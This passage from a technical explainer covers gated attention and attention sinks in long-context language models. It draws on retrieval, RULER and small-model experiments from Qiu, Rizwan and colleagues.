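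This gate is less flexible than that of Qiu and colleagues because it depends only on the scores. It can't close a head whose scores are high, and a fixed b becomes less effective as the text gets longer. If every score is zero, Z is the number of tokens. With b = 5, the gate is then 0.40 for 100 tokens but 0.985 for 10,000, even though the extra tokens are no more relevant.

The retrieval study tested such a term in a model with 0.6 billion parameters that had to name the right document among 10,000, in a context of about a million tokens. The term raised accuracy only from 0.2 to 2.5 per cent. Logarithmic scaling of the scores, a remedy for dilution described earlier, raised it to about 17 per cent. The learned term can't restore a relevant document's advantage because it reduces the attention weights of relevant and irrelevant documents by the same factor.

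### Very long texts

Some large models with very long context windows now use gates. Kim and colleagues report that Qwen3-Next, from Alibaba's Qwen team, adopted the gate of Qiu and colleagues. The clearest example from 2026 is Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights and a context window of a million tokens. According to Rizwan and colleagues, 24 of its 93 layers combine softmax attention with a gate. The other 69 use a form of linear attention that stores the past in a fixed-size memory, so they have no softmax weights that must sum to one.

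Qiu and colleagues found that gating helped most on texts longer than those used in training. They trained a gated and an ungated model on texts of up to 32,000 tokens and tested them on RULER, a set of long-context tasks. At 32,000 tokens, the gated model scored 79.8 and the ungated one 79.5, so the sink did little harm at that length. After they altered the rotary position encoding to extend both models to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 at the new length and the ungated one 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the ungated model's sinks may adapt badly to the altered encoding.

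Such scores don't show which tokens receive attention. Qiu and colleagues measured first-token attention on ordinary test text, and Rizwan and colleagues note that the technical report on Kimi K3 gives benchmark results but no sink measurements. The retrieval study provides limited evidence from an ungated model. In the layer it examined most closely, six of the 16 heads still acted as sinks at about a million tokens. The model encodes each document separately, so every document has its own first token, and these heads spread their weight evenly over the documents.

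Small models can't yet substitute for large ones. When Rizwan and colleagues added a gate to their million-weight model, average attention to the first token fell from 31.6 to 26.1 per cent, but the three ungated runs alone ranged from 8.9 to 45.5 per cent. The gate's average value was 0.69, compared with 0.12 in the model of Qiu and colleagues, so it had hardly learned to close after 1,500 training steps.
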